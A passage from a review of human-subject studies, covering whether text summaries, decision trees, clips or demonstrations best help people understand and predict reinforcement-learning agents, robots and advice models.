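The test is better suited to a more modest task, such as a developer working out which of several trained versions of an agent a summary describes, or whether two versions behave differently at all. With either medium, people identified the right agent at rates well above chance after a short tutorial and without any training in reinforcement learning. But if each person's three answers were independent, only about a third of either group would have got all three right and earned the bonus.

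### An earlier comparison in Ms. Pac-Man

Pierson asked people more demanding questions in an earlier experiment, reported in a master's thesis at Washington State University, *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*. The experiment compared video summaries of Ms. Pac-Man agents with explanations built from data about their play. The thesis led to a journal article, *Comparing explanations in RL* (Pierson, Arendt and colleagues, 2024).

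Pierson trained eight agents and altered HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to produce video summaries of their strategies and collect a broad range of data about how they interacted with the game. Pierson used the data to build a data-based explanation as an alternative to the video. Each of the 232 participants answered questions about two agents from a set of four, using the video summary, the data-based explanation or both. The design was between-subject, so people who had only the video had not already studied the data, unlike the SySLLM participants, who had studied both media.

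The questions came much closer to testing what people could do with their knowledge. Participants had to predict the agents' next moves, identify which parts of the game mattered to the agents, recognise what put the agents at risk and judge their overall ability. Participants answered more questions about the agents and their strategies correctly with the data-based explanations, although which explanation helped more depended on the context.

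This result doesn't show that text works better than clips, because Pierson's "data-based" alternative could include figures and charts as well as sentences. The comparison also differs from SySLLM's in content, since a summary of data can cover far more of an agent's play than a short video can. The result fits better with Septon and colleagues' finding, from adding charts of expected rewards, that viewers of clips can miss information that researchers can extract from the agent and present directly. Clips also did worse here when people had to answer a wider range of questions, so the tie in the SySLLM study is less reassuring for advocates of clips.

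Pierson also asked participants how much they trusted their assessments and found that trust did not directly correlate with performance. Pierson recommends measuring the two separately.

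## Do people perform best with the explanation they prefer?

Admoni and colleagues measured preference in one task and accuracy in another, so their results are weak evidence about whether people prefer the explanations that help them most. Other researchers have measured both in the same task, but they compared text with diagrams, computer code or coloured maps, and none used clips. Their results are evidence about whether people understand best with the explanation they prefer, but not about whether text works better than demonstrations.

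### One driving policy in four formats

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, asked 231 people to predict what a simulated self-driving car would do on a three-lane highway. The car's policy was a decision tree, a set of questions about the situation in which each answer leads to either another question or an action. The researchers took the tree from 200 driving policies that members of the public had written. It was three questions deep, so it had eight possible end points.

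Each participant saw the policy in one of four formats:

- **Tree.** A diagram of the questions and actions.
- **Basic text.** A paragraph that a simple template produced from the tree.
- **Simplified text.** The same content in plainer language, with indentation.
- **Program.** A set of if-else statements, as in computer code.

All four contained the same rules, which the car followed. Differences between the groups should therefore come from the format and wording, not the content, unlike in the SySLLM study.

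Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car, then four eight-second clips. After each clip they chose the car's next actions from five options, such as moving right and speeding up, and stated how confident they were. They then answered the same four questions with the explanation available. Finally, they filled in a questionnaire about usefulness, ease of use, attitude, trust and intention to use.

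The researchers counted correct answers and also calculated a score that takes confidence into account. Confidence runs from 0.2 ("not confident") to 1 ("extremely confident"). A correct answer adds its confidence to the total and a wrong answer subtracts it:

score = total with the explanation − total without it

Suppose a participant first gets two answers right and two wrong, all with a confidence of 0.6. Her total is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. With the explanation, she gets three right at 0.8 and one wrong at 0.4, for a total of 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.0. Her score is the difference between the two totals, 2.0, on a scale from −8 to 8.

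The score can also rise even if no answer changes. If she had kept her original answers but become extremely confident in the two correct ones and not confident in the two wrong ones, her new total would be 1 + 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.6. She would have learned which answers to doubt, which is useful, but her predictions about the car would be no more accurate than before.

### Better predictions, lower ratings

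People with the tree got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people with the simplified text (95% interval roughly 0.5 to 2.0, calculated from the standard errors), and 1.1 more than people with the basic text (roughly 0.4 to 1.8). Even the low end of each range is a useful improvement on a four-question test. On the confidence-weighted score, people with the tree scored 2.5 points higher than people with the simplified text, and people with the program scored 1.4 points higher than the simplified-text group.

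The ratings partly went the other way. The table compares the tree and the program with the simplified text.

| Measure | Tree | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-weighted score | Higher (p < 0.001) | Higher (p < 0.05) |
| Perceived usefulness | Lower (p < 0.05) | Lower (p < 0.001) |
| Ease of use | No difference reported | Lower (p < 0.001) |
| Intention to use | No difference reported | Lower (p < 0.05) |
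| Trust | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that people found text more usable than trees but predicted better with trees. The evidence for better prediction is much stronger than the evidence for the difference in usability. Only the simplified text beat the tree in ratings, and only on usefulness. The published estimate of that gap gives a p-value of about 0.02, which would not be significant after a strict correction for comparing all six pairs of formats. Preference and performance differ more clearly for the program. People rated it well below the simplified text on both usefulness and ease of use, yet their scores improved more with it.

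Simplifying the text apparently did not improve people's predictions. They scored an estimated tenth of a question lower with the simplified version than with the basic one, a negligible difference. The researchers had included the simplified version to test whether it was easier to understand, as they expected.

The questionnaire also didn't strictly measure preference, because each participant saw only one format and never chose between them. Its statements were about the agent, such as "I trust this explainable agent", so some participants may have rated the car's driving as well as the explanation. One result makes this more likely. Some participants saw an opening video in which the car crossed a finish line, and others saw it crash, although it followed the same policy in both. Those who saw it finish had a better attitude towards the agent, but the two groups' prediction scores did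 not differ significantly.

### Programmers and beginners

Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any experience with computer science. Compared with them, beginners did better with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. This could mean that beginners predicted best with the text, or only that they trailed the experienced participants by less when using it.

An early version of the study, *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022), supports the first reading, since it describes beginners' scores with the simplified text as "significantly better". The journal version refers only to "relative" scores, and this more cautious wording fits the numbers better. About 80% of participants were beginners. If they had done no better with the tree than with the simplified text, the other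 20% would have had to score more than 12 points higher with the tree, on a scale that spans only 16, to produce an average advantage of 2.5. Assuming that the 2.5 points describe the average participant, beginners probably did better with the tree too, but by a smaller margin than the others.

Experience changed the ratings in the same direction. Each text's lead over the program in perceived usefulness shrank as experience increased. Some beginners found the program unhelpful. One called it "functionally useless", and another complained that it made them doubt their first choice.

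Participants had filled in a short survey on whether they were visual or verbal learners, but their answers had no significant effect on ratings or predictions. One person who got text wrote that they were "better with visual learning" and went back to guessing from the video. Such beliefs may affect whether people bother to read an explanation, even if they don't affect how much people would learn from it.

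### An assistant that is wrong 30% of the time

In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), Silva, Schrum and colleagues describe two experiments in which people had to decide when to ignore advice. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city laid out as a seven-by-seven grid. At each junction, an assistant suggested a turn and gave a reason. About 30% of the time it suggested the opposite of the best direction, and following this advice usually led to a roadblock or a much longer route.

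Participants could tell whether the advice was good from the reasons given for it. Reasons for good advice mentioned only the route or obstacles such as construction sites, while reasons for bad advice mentioned something irrelevant, such as the weather, the radio or rush hour. A participant who read "I think we should continue straight because it didn't rain last night" should therefore turn. The researchers told participants about this rule beforehand. They wrote all the explanations by hand and presented them in three formats: a sentence, a decision tree with one path highlighted, or a feature map, which highlighted parts of the driver's view like a saliency map, so a highlighted sky meant the advice was bad.

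In the first experiment, 30 people, mostly students, each completed nine journeys, three with each format. They ranked the sentences well above the maps, and the maps well above the trees (p < 0.001 for each comparison). Performance partly matched this ranking, since people accepted bad advice significantly less often with sentences than with maps (p = 0.002). According to the paper's summary, people made fewer mistakes with sentences than with the other formats, but the detailed results show no significant advantage over trees.

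Trees did better on one measure. After a mistake, people using trees were less likely to make another straight away. The measure was consecutive mistakes as a share of all mistakes, so this doesn't mean that people made fewer mistakes overall with trees. Silva and colleagues suggest that a tree makes it easier to see why the last decision was wrong. People also took longer to read the trees, which may have made them think harder.

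The group's favourite format was also a good one. But when the researchers grouped participants by favourite format, they found no sign that people did best with the one they liked. The study had 30 participants, most of whom probably favoured the sentences, so it could have detected only a strong pattern.

The task may also have made the sentences seem more effective than they were. There were only six, and a few participants said they found it easier to memorise the correct ones than to apply the rule. Some mistakes had little to do with understanding, because people sometimes recognised bad advice but followed it anyway when it pointed towards the goal, hoping it would be right this time.

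### Giving people what they like or what helps them

The researchers fixed the memorisation problem before their second experiment by increasing the number of sentences from six to 47 and making the trees and maps more complicated. They then built a system that chose a format for each person at each junction. It kept two sets of probabilities. One favoured the formats the person liked, according to a yes-or-no question after every junction about whether they wanted more explanations of that kind. The other favoured the formats with which the person made few mistakes. The system combined them:

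chance of showing a format = λ × (chance based on liking) + (1 − λ) × (chance based on performance)

The weight λ came from a neural network that predicted which way the driver would turn. If the network gave a 90% probability that she would take the best turn, λ was 0.9 and the system mostly followed her preferences. If it gave an 80% probability that she would take a particular wrong turn, λ was 0.2 and the system mostly chose what had worked for her. Suppose she disliked trees but did well with them, so that trees had a 10% chance based on preference and a 60% chance based on performance. The system would show her a tree 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15% of the time in the first case, and 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60% = 50% of the time in the second.

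Sixty people took part. Each used this balanced system for three journeys and one of four alternatives for another three.

| Alternative to the balanced system | People | Accepting bad advice | Extra steps | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by liking alone | 12 | Balanced better (p = 0.02) | Balanced better (p = 0.04) | Alternative got more "yes" answers (p = 0.02), but no significant difference afterwards |
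| Chosen at random | 12 | Balanced better (p = 0.03) | No significant difference | Balanced better afterwards (p = 0.04) |
| Chosen by performance alone | 24 | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Sentences only | 12 | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The first row is the most relevant to the question. When the system gave people the formats they asked for, they approved of more explanations along the way but followed more bad advice and took longer routes. Afterwards, they described the balanced system as suiting them better, but the difference was not significant. Silva and colleagues think people cared more about reaching the goal than about getting their favourite format.

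These results are only suggestive. The researchers ran 20 tests across the four comparisons, and about one would come out significant by chance. Five did, but all had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. The last row is weaker still because Silva and colleagues infer that the balanced system won't do worse than the best single format, and 12 people are far too few to show that two systems are equally good. The researchers estimate that a thorough study would have needed more than 240 participants.

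### When everyone disliked the text

People don't prefer text in every comparison. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) tested PolicyExplainer, which lets people ask an agent why it takes an action, why it doesn't take another, and when it takes a given action. PolicyExplainer trains a decision tree to imitate the agent, then answers by drawing the relevant rule as a coloured line through the conditions that led to the action.

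The researchers compared these drawings with written answers from an older technique by Hayes and Shah. According to the review *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, that technique relies on readable labels attached by a person to the program's actions and variables. The answers listed every condition under which the agent would act as it did, which could make sentences very long even for a simple task.

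Ten computer science graduate students, none of them experts in reinforcement learning, used both text and drawings to understand a taxi agent that picks up and drops off a passenger on a small grid. All ten preferred the drawings and rated them 6 or 7 out of 7 for ease of understanding. They rated the text 5 or lower, with six people giving it 1 or 2. Several gave up on the text, including one who said it "made no sense".

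The comparison was uneven because PolicyExplainer answered "when" questions with only the three most common situations, while the text listed all of them. Participants using PolicyExplainer could also consult its other charts. Mishra and colleagues measured how long participants took to say they thought they understood the agent, but didn't test whether they understood it correctly, so the study can't show whether the drawings improved understanding. It does show that a preference for text depends on the text. Most people preferred SySLLM's fluent paragraphs to clips, but all the students in this study preferred drawings to an exhaustive list of conditions.

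### Why liking and performance come apart

Effort explains a good deal of what people disliked. The students abandoned text that took too much work, beginners objected to computer code, and the trees that came last in Silva and colleagues' rankings were also the slowest to read. But an explanation that takes effort can still be useful, and the trees seem to have helped people avoid a second mistake. Effort also doesn't explain every preference, since people read the maps faster than the trees but still liked the maps less than the sentences.

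The wording of a text may affect how much people like it more than how much they learn from it. In Tambwekar and Gombolay's study, the simplified text was the only one rated more useful than the tree, but people made no better predictions with it than with the basic version. There must be a limit to this, because people will learn less from a text if they dislike it enough to stop reading.

Performance also depended on whether the format suited the task. To predict the car's next move from a tree, people could answer up to three questions about the clip and read off the result, whereas readers of a paragraph first had to find the part that applied. When the task was to spot bad advice, the word "rain" in a sentence revealed the problem immediately, while viewers of a map had to notice that the sky was the wrong colour. Preference and performance matched in the navigation task, perhaps because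 the format people liked happened to make the clue obvious. In Towers and colleagues' goal identification study, too, ratings matched accuracy for some explanations but not for others.

Computer science experience shifted people's preferences and their performance in the same direction. It made them less favourable to text relative to code, and it also reduced how well they did with simplified text relative to code. A programmer who asks for code may therefore be right to do so, even if people's ratings are a poor way to choose one format for everybody.

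Feedback may also matter. Drivers in the navigation task soon learned of a wrong turn, because they met a roadblock and had to go back. Tambwekar and Gombolay describe no such feedback in their prediction task, so a participant who liked reading the simplified text could finish the study without discovering that it had misled her about the car. This would help explain why drivers did fairly well with their favourite format, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure.

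## When does telling teach better than showing?

When researchers compare text with clips of an agent, the two usually contain different information, as they did in the SySLLM study. Psychologists have made cleaner comparisons by having people teach each other. The teachers all have the same knowledge, and the experimenter decides whether they may explain it or only act it out.

### Which objects to collect

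In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) paired people online for a ten-round game. In each round the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot among 20 coloured shapes, enough time to visit only one cluster of five. Each object was worth between −10 and 10 points, but the learner could see only its colour and shape. Circles earned points, triangles earned nothing and squares lost points, and colour determined how many points a circle earned or a square lost. For half the players the best objects were pink circles, worth 8 to 10 points each, and for the other half they were yellow circles.

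Teachers watched each round and could see what every object was worth. Some then sent the learner written messages, while others replayed the same level with the learner watching. Some teachers in each group could also see the learner's screen. The rest saw only the point values, so they didn't know which objects were pink or round. Two more groups played without a teacher.

| Teaching | Number | Mean score | Helpfulness, out of 6 |
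|---|---|---|---|
| Language, teacher sees colours and shapes | 42 pairs | 100 | 4.83 |
| Demonstration, teacher sees colours and shapes | 36 pairs | 98 | 4.16 |
| Language, teacher sees only point values | 39 pairs | 59 | 3.83 |
| Demonstration, teacher sees only point values | 47 pairs | 105 | 4.58 |
| No teacher, player sees colours and shapes | 55 players | 59 | – |
| No teacher, player sees point values | 56 players | 168 | – |

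When teacher and learner shared a view, language and demonstration led to almost the same score. But the 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 21 points in favour of demonstration to 25 in favour of language, so, as in the SySLLM study, the result doesn't prove the two are equally good.

The result without a shared view is much clearer. Learners with written messages scored no better than people with no teacher, while learners with demonstrations scored 46 points more (95% interval roughly 30 to 62).

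The messages show why. Teachers who saw the colours and shapes wrote things like "pink is high positive", which was still true in the next round. Teachers who saw only the values had to refer to places or to the learner's last moves, as in "top left corner is the best", which was true in that round but little use once the objects had changed. Shape and colour names made up 24% of the words in the first group's messages and 2% in the second's.

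Demonstrators didn't need to describe what the learner saw. Most played as well as they could. A teacher who knew only that an object was worth 9 points steered the robot to it, and the learner saw the robot collect a pink circle.

The 127 learners who filled in a survey afterwards gave the lowest helpfulness ratings to language teachers who couldn't see the colours and shapes, so they noticed when teaching failed. But when the teacher shared their view, they rated language 0.67 points above demonstration, although learners scored about the same with both. The researchers did not report a test of that gap on its own. Their published standard error implies a p-value of about 0.06, so the gap may be due to chance, but it resembles the preference for text in the SySLLM study.

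### Precise words, broad demonstrations

Learners with similar scores could still believe different things about the objects. To find out what they believed, Sumers and colleagues fitted a model to each learner's choices in the last three rounds. It gives a weight to each of 19 features: four colours, three shapes and the 12 combinations of the two. An object's utility, U, is the sum of the weights of its features, and the probability that the learner picks it up is

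e^U / (1 + e^U)

Suppose a learner has a weight of 2 on "circle" and zero on everything else. U is then 2 for every circle, so she picks up 88% of the circles she meets. Another learner has a weight of 2 on the combination "pink circle" and zero on everything else. She also picks up 88% of pink circles, but U is 0 for white circles, so she picks up only half of them.

Learners who had watched demonstrations correctly gave more weight to circles in general, but only learners with written messages from a teacher who shared their view gave enough weight to the most valuable combination of colour and shape. This was hard to learn from demonstrations because the score was a total. Someone who watches the teacher collect three circles for 18 points can't tell that two were worth 8 each and the third only 2.

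The precision of language also had a drawback, because many teachers named the best object immediately but mentioned only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless. Sumers and colleagues suggest starting with demonstrations to convey the general behaviour and then correcting particular mistakes in words, though they did not test this combination.

### Simple rules and complicated ones

In a second study, *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) varied how complicated the lesson was. The first experiment had 416 participants in 208 pairs. There were eight kinds of object, each blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, and each kind was worth plus or minus one point. The simplest rules depended on one feature, such as pink objects being good. Intermediate rules depended on two, for instance that solid pink objects and hollow blue ones were good and all others bad.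 The most complicated rules depended on all three. After ten rounds, learners had to say whether each kind was good or bad.

Learners knew more when their teachers had used language, and the advantage grew with the complexity of the rule. The published regression implies that language multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.2 for the simplest rules, 2.3 for the intermediate ones and 3.6 for the most complex. These figures are approximate because the regression assumes that the advantage grows steadily, but the growth was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

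Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. If a teacher happened to collect mostly triangles, a learner might conclude that all triangles were good and everything else was bad. The evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.045), and the researchers point out that some teachers may have simplified the harder rules on purpose.

Language had a clear advantage here but none in the 2020 game, where teachers could also name colours and shapes. The most likely explanation is that the tests differed. The later questionnaire asked about every kind of object, whereas a learner in the earlier game could score fairly well knowing only that circles were good. Scores in the earlier game may therefore not have reflected what language added.

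### Why language needs shared terms

The second experiment of 2023, with 568 people, again hid the colours, shapes and fills from some of the teachers, this time using only the simple and intermediate rules. Hiding these features severely impaired teaching by language but had little effect on teaching by demonstration. Most learners eventually worked out the simple rules, but even with these rules, pairs who used language when the teacher could not see the features earned fewer points over the ten rounds than pairs who used demonstrations, apparently because the learners taught by language took longer to find the rule.

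These teachers could in principle have conveyed more than a demonstrator, and one listed the value of every object in every round, but most didn't. Although they sent more text than teachers who could see the features, their learners understood less.

Sumers and colleagues illustrate this with chess. "Rooks move along rows and columns" is an efficient lesson for anyone who knows what a rook is. Without that word, a teacher can only describe how the piece in the corner moves, and the listener has to guess which other pieces move the same way. So language can convey a rule directly if both people have words for the things in it. A demonstration gives examples and leaves the learner to work out the rule. People do this in different ways, as Lage and colleagues found with clips of agents.

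The learner has to do that work, and the teacher may not notice. With intermediate rules, people who taught by demonstration found the game easy, but their learners found it hard. Teachers and learners who used language agreed about the difficulty. A developer who already knows what an agent does may similarly misjudge how clear its clips are to a newcomer.

### Showing and doing

A person teaching by example can choose helpful examples. To teach someone what even numbers are, 2, 18 and 202 are much better examples than 2, 2 and 2, which would probably make the learner think the lesson was about the number 2. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to actions, separating doing a task from showing someone how to do it.

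Suppose a player can reach a goal by two equally short routes. One crosses white tiles, which everyone knows are safe. The other crosses orange tiles, which may be safe or may cost points. If orange is safe, a player who is only doing the task takes each route half the time. If orange is dangerous, she always takes the white route. An observer who starts out undecided can work backwards from the route:

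belief that orange is safe = P(route if safe) / [P(route if safe) + P(route if dangerous)]

If the player crosses the orange tiles, the observer's belief that orange is safe rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0) = 100%. If she takes the white route, it falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 33%. So when orange is safe, taking the white route can push the observer towards the wrong answer, even though it is a good way of doing the task.

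A player who is showing the task takes the observer's reasoning into account:

P(showing a route) = belief^α / sum of belief^α over all routes

Here "belief" is how strongly the observer would believe the truth after seeing that route, and α measures how hard the player tries to be informative. She takes the orange route 1 / (1 + 0.33) = 75% of the time if α is 1, and 99% of the time if α is 4.

People behaved much as the model predicted. In one experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with three colours of tile, knowing which colours were safe. Half played only for points. The other half also knew that someone would watch them and then have to cross a different grid. The first group took efficient routes, while the second made detours over the safe colours and doubled back to squares they had already visited, an average of 1.38 times compared with 0.10 for the first group. An algorithm that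 infers rewards from behaviour learned more accurately from the second group's routes.

Human observers also learned more from routes meant to teach. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) showed the recorded routes to new participants, and the odds of correctly judging whether a colour was safe were about 1.5 times as high for the teaching routes. A harder version added green "jumper" tiles that could carry a player over the next square. These worked either three times in four or one time in four. Players who were trying to teach jumped more often, and sometimes risked landing on a red penalty square to show that they expected the jump to succeed. Their demonstrations more than doubled the odds that an observer judged the jumpers correctly. The observers were no more confident, however, so they don't seem to have noticed how much better their evidence was.

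Ho and colleagues also told some observers that the player was trying to teach them. This multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.14 in the experiment with coloured tiles and had no effect in the one with jumpers. Telling viewers that someone chose an agent's clips to be informative would therefore probably help little, so the clips themselves have to be informative.

Clips show a trained agent taking the routes its training has favoured, and it won't step on an orange tile just to show that the tile is safe. A program that selects clips can partly make up for this by finding episodes in which the agent happened to cross orange, or by placing the agent in a scene where its behaviour will rule out a particular misunderstanding, as Qian and colleagues' system did. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method from the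 same line of work, called machine teaching. The method chooses a robot's demonstrations according to what the viewer currently believes about the robot's rewards, which HIGHLIGHTS does not consider. Teaching through chosen demonstrations doesn't always work, and the researchers behind the 2022 paper had earlier tried introducing demonstrations in a graded order with no significant gain in learning.

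The demonstrators in the object-collecting games also mostly played for points rather than to teach, although their own points did not count. In the second experiment of the 2023 study, 75% of their demonstrations earned the highest possible score for the level. In the 2020 study, the researchers found no clear teaching strategy even in the demonstrations that scored lower. Perhaps eight seconds was too short for instructive detours. These demonstrations are therefore a better stand-in for clips of a trained agent than skilled teaching would have been, but the advantage of language for complicated rules might shrink if the examples were better.

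### Artificial teachers

Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, simulated both kinds of teaching with neural networks. The teacher sent the student either a message of ten symbols, in a code the two developed during training, or two examples of choosing the best of three objects. Demonstrations worked better when there were three colours and three shapes, but language worked better as the numbers rose to six of each. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because the number of possible examples grows much faster than the number of useful generalisations, such as "red is good". There are 84 ways to pick three objects from the nine in the simplest version, and 7,140 from the 36 in the hardest.

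In the simulations, as in the research on showing, students learned more from examples the teacher had selected than from random ones. But the advantage of demonstration in the easiest task may not apply to people. It arose because the invented code worked less well in situations that were not in the networks' training. People already share a language, and in the human experiments demonstrations did no better than language, even for the simplest rules, as long as the teacher could see the features.

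### Skills that are hard to put into words

Some lessons involve no rule that a teacher could easily state. In *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018) had an experienced tutor spend five minutes teaching students to strike sharp flakes from a piece of flint. Of the 71 students, 23 received only spoken instruction, 27 only gestures, 11 both, and 10 no instruction. Speech alone produced worse flakes than gestures on all four measures and was not significantly better than no instruction. Adding speech to gestures brought no significant improvement, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate one.

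Students who received only speech were nevertheless more satisfied than those who received nothing, on two of the three questions. Overall, students rated speech lower than gestures, so their ratings were a fair guide to which kind of teaching was better, but not to whether speech had helped at all.

The comparison is loose, because an agent's user usually has to understand a movement rather than perform it. It is most relevant to robots. Users can read that a robot arm slows down near people, but they may learn more from a clip if they need to know how close the arm comes or how abruptly it brakes.

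It's hard to predict whether watching something or reading an exact description of it will have more effect. Kasran, Hughes and De Houwer (2022) compared the two in *Learning via instructions about observations*, which reports four experiments, two on liking and two on fear. For example, some people watched a man taste two cookies, liking one and disliking the other, while others only read about his reactions. Reading changed people's responses in every experiment, but the results were mixed on whether it changed them as much as watching did. The researchers think this may depend on the kind of information. Liking a cookie is very different from understanding an agent's policy, but these results are a reason not to expect one medium to work better in every case.

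### What to expect from agent summaries

If these findings carry over to agents, text should help most when a policy follows a rule with several conditions. Suppose an agent follows the right-hand wall until it finds the key, then retraces its steps if it has already passed the door and otherwise keeps following the wall. This rule fits in one sentence. A viewer would need clips of all three situations and would have to notice that the agent's behavior depends on the key and the door. She might well conclude that the agent simply follows walls.

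Clips should work about as well as text for a policy with one obvious habit. This fits the similar scores in the SySLLM study, where a rough idea of each agent was often enough, as it was in the 2020 game. Text might have a larger advantage if people had to distinguish agents that followed similar rules with different exceptions.

Text should also work better when the writer and the reader share terms for what is on the screen. SySLLM had this advantage, because its captions mention keys, doors and walls, which readers can see for themselves. If the records contained only coordinates or sensor readings, the language model would be much like the teachers who couldn't see colours and shapes. It might write that an agent avoids the region where x is greater than 7, which is accurate but of little use to a viewer who sees a kitchen. Clips should work better in that case, because they show the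 scene as the viewer knows it. Even a shared word is not always enough, as Merker and colleagues found with the robot and the laptop.

The experiments may not apply directly to agents. The human teachers watched their learners play and could respond to mistakes after every round, whereas a policy summary is usually finished before anyone reads it. Language teachers probably benefited more from this than demonstrators, most of whom just played their best whatever the learner had done, so the results may overstate how well text would work in a fixed summary. However, the learners could not reply or ask questions, and letting them do so might have helped language teachers who lacked a shared view.

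The demonstrations also had an advantage over clips of agents. Learners watched the teacher play the level they had just attempted, so they could compare each move with their own, and then they practised on a new level. Someone watching a HIGHLIGHTS summary sees unfamiliar situations and usually has no chance to try anything.

The most important difference is that the teachers in the experiments could see the correct value of every object, and those values followed a rule that fits in a sentence. A language model has to infer an agent's policy and can get it wrong. A neural network's policy may not follow any rule that short, in which case a readable text has to simplify it. In the experiments, mainly the people watching demonstrations oversimplified. With a text summary, the writer may oversimplify instead, and the reader would have no examples to check it against.

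## What the largest studies of explanation usefulness found

The experiments that measured both liking and performance had between ten and 231 participants, so larger ones are a useful check on whether the two really diverge. The SySLLM study, with 192 participants, and the driving study, with 231, are large for research on explaining agents. Experiments on AI models that give people advice, such as an estimate of a flat's sale price, can have thousands.

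A study's ability to detect a difference depends more on the number of people in each group than on the total number of participants. With 30 people in each of two groups, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. With 100 in each group, it has the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4, and with 250, about 0.25. If researchers divide 1,600 people among three tasks and several conditions, each comparison may be no more sensitive than the one in the SySLLM study.

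### Adding words to a video of a robot

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared a text summary with live displays of a robot's internal state. The robot had learned to open medicine bottles with safety caps from 64 human demonstrations. It chose its actions by combining a planner, which had learned the usual order of steps such as grasping, pushing and twisting, with a touch model, which used the forces on the gripper to estimate what a person would do next.

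All 150 participants, in five groups of 30, watched two videos of the robot, one in which it opened a bottle and one in which it failed. One group saw nothing else. Three groups also saw a live panel beside the video, which showed one group the planner's steps, another the forces on the gripper, and the third both. The fifth group read a short text at the end of each video explaining why the robot had succeeded or failed. One text lists the key actions as pushing the cap three times and twisting it three times.

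Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt with no panel or text and predicted the robot's next action at several points, choosing from eight options. The table shows the averages from *Supplementary Materials for A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019).

| What participants saw | Trust | Correct predictions |
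|---|---|---|
| Video only | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Video and text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Video and forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Video and planner's steps | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Video, planner's steps and forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |

Edmonds and colleagues conclude that a text summary is not an effective way to gain trust. People who read the text trusted the robot about 12 points less than people who saw both panels (p = 0.022), and no more than people who saw only the video. But they predicted the robot's actions better than the video-only group (p = 0.036), and not significantly worse than people with panels. The 95% interval for the prediction gap between the text and the combined panels, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from 16 percentage points in favour of the panels to 6 in favour of the text. The text probably helped people predict the robot's actions, which the trust ratings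 alone would not have shown.

Some of these differences may be due to chance, because five groups make ten possible pairs on each measure. After a strict correction for all ten comparisons, only two results would remain significant: the people who saw the planner's steps, with or without the forces, predicted better than those who saw only the video.

Every group watched the videos, so the experiment measures what text adds to video. Admoni and colleagues planned a similar combination. The text raised accuracy by 11 points, with an interval from about 1 to 21. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether text is worse than a diagram, because the text came after the action and gave much less detail than the diagram.

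More trust is also not always better. All participants had seen the robot succeed once and fail once, and a trust rating of 82 is better than 70 only if the robot is reliable enough to justify it. Someone who correctly predicts that the robot will twist a locked cap without pushing it first might trust it less. Edmonds and colleagues nevertheless treat prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust, on the grounds that people trust what they can predict.

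Han and Yanco ran a much larger robot experiment, with 665 people, which Han, Williams and Yanco (2022) summarise in *Mixed-Reality Robot Behavior Replay*. While collecting parts, a mobile robot had picked up a torn piece of wood that it mistook for part of a gearbox, taken a detour around an obstacle, and put a part in the wrong section of a tray. Participants had to work out where it had picked up the wood, why it had made the detour and which section it had used. To help them, the robot repeated its movements, projected images of what it had detected onto the scene, replayed its speech, or combined these.

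People did best overall when speech, projection and a replay of the robot's movements were combined. The best single medium depended on the question. Speech alone quickly told people which section of the tray the robot had used, which is easy to put into words. Projection alone was enough for 60% of people to infer the reason for the detour. For the question about the piece of wood, speech or projection helped more people answer quickly, but more people also reported that they could not get the answer. Watching the robot repeat its movements took longer but led people to accurate answers.

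The ratings of trust and workload were inconclusive, even with 665 people, so they gave designers little basis for choosing a medium. The performance results gave useful guidance, but the replays explained single past events, so the experiment can't show which medium best conveys a robot's whole policy.

### Predicting a system and noticing its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, to test whether people make better use of a model when they can see how it works. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each flat. Only some of them could see the model's formula. The simplest formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Within each experiment, everyone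 saw the same flats and predictions, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom had no model. For each flat, the others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-fact formula guessed the model's predictions more accurately than the other groups (p < 0.001). But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model with a hidden formula (p = 0.5). Both groups would have made better estimates by copying the model.

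To test whether people would notice a mistake, the researchers then invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone, which made the predicted price implausibly high. People who could see the formula had the best chance of noticing this, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not see it (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

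In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model. The researchers could then measure how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

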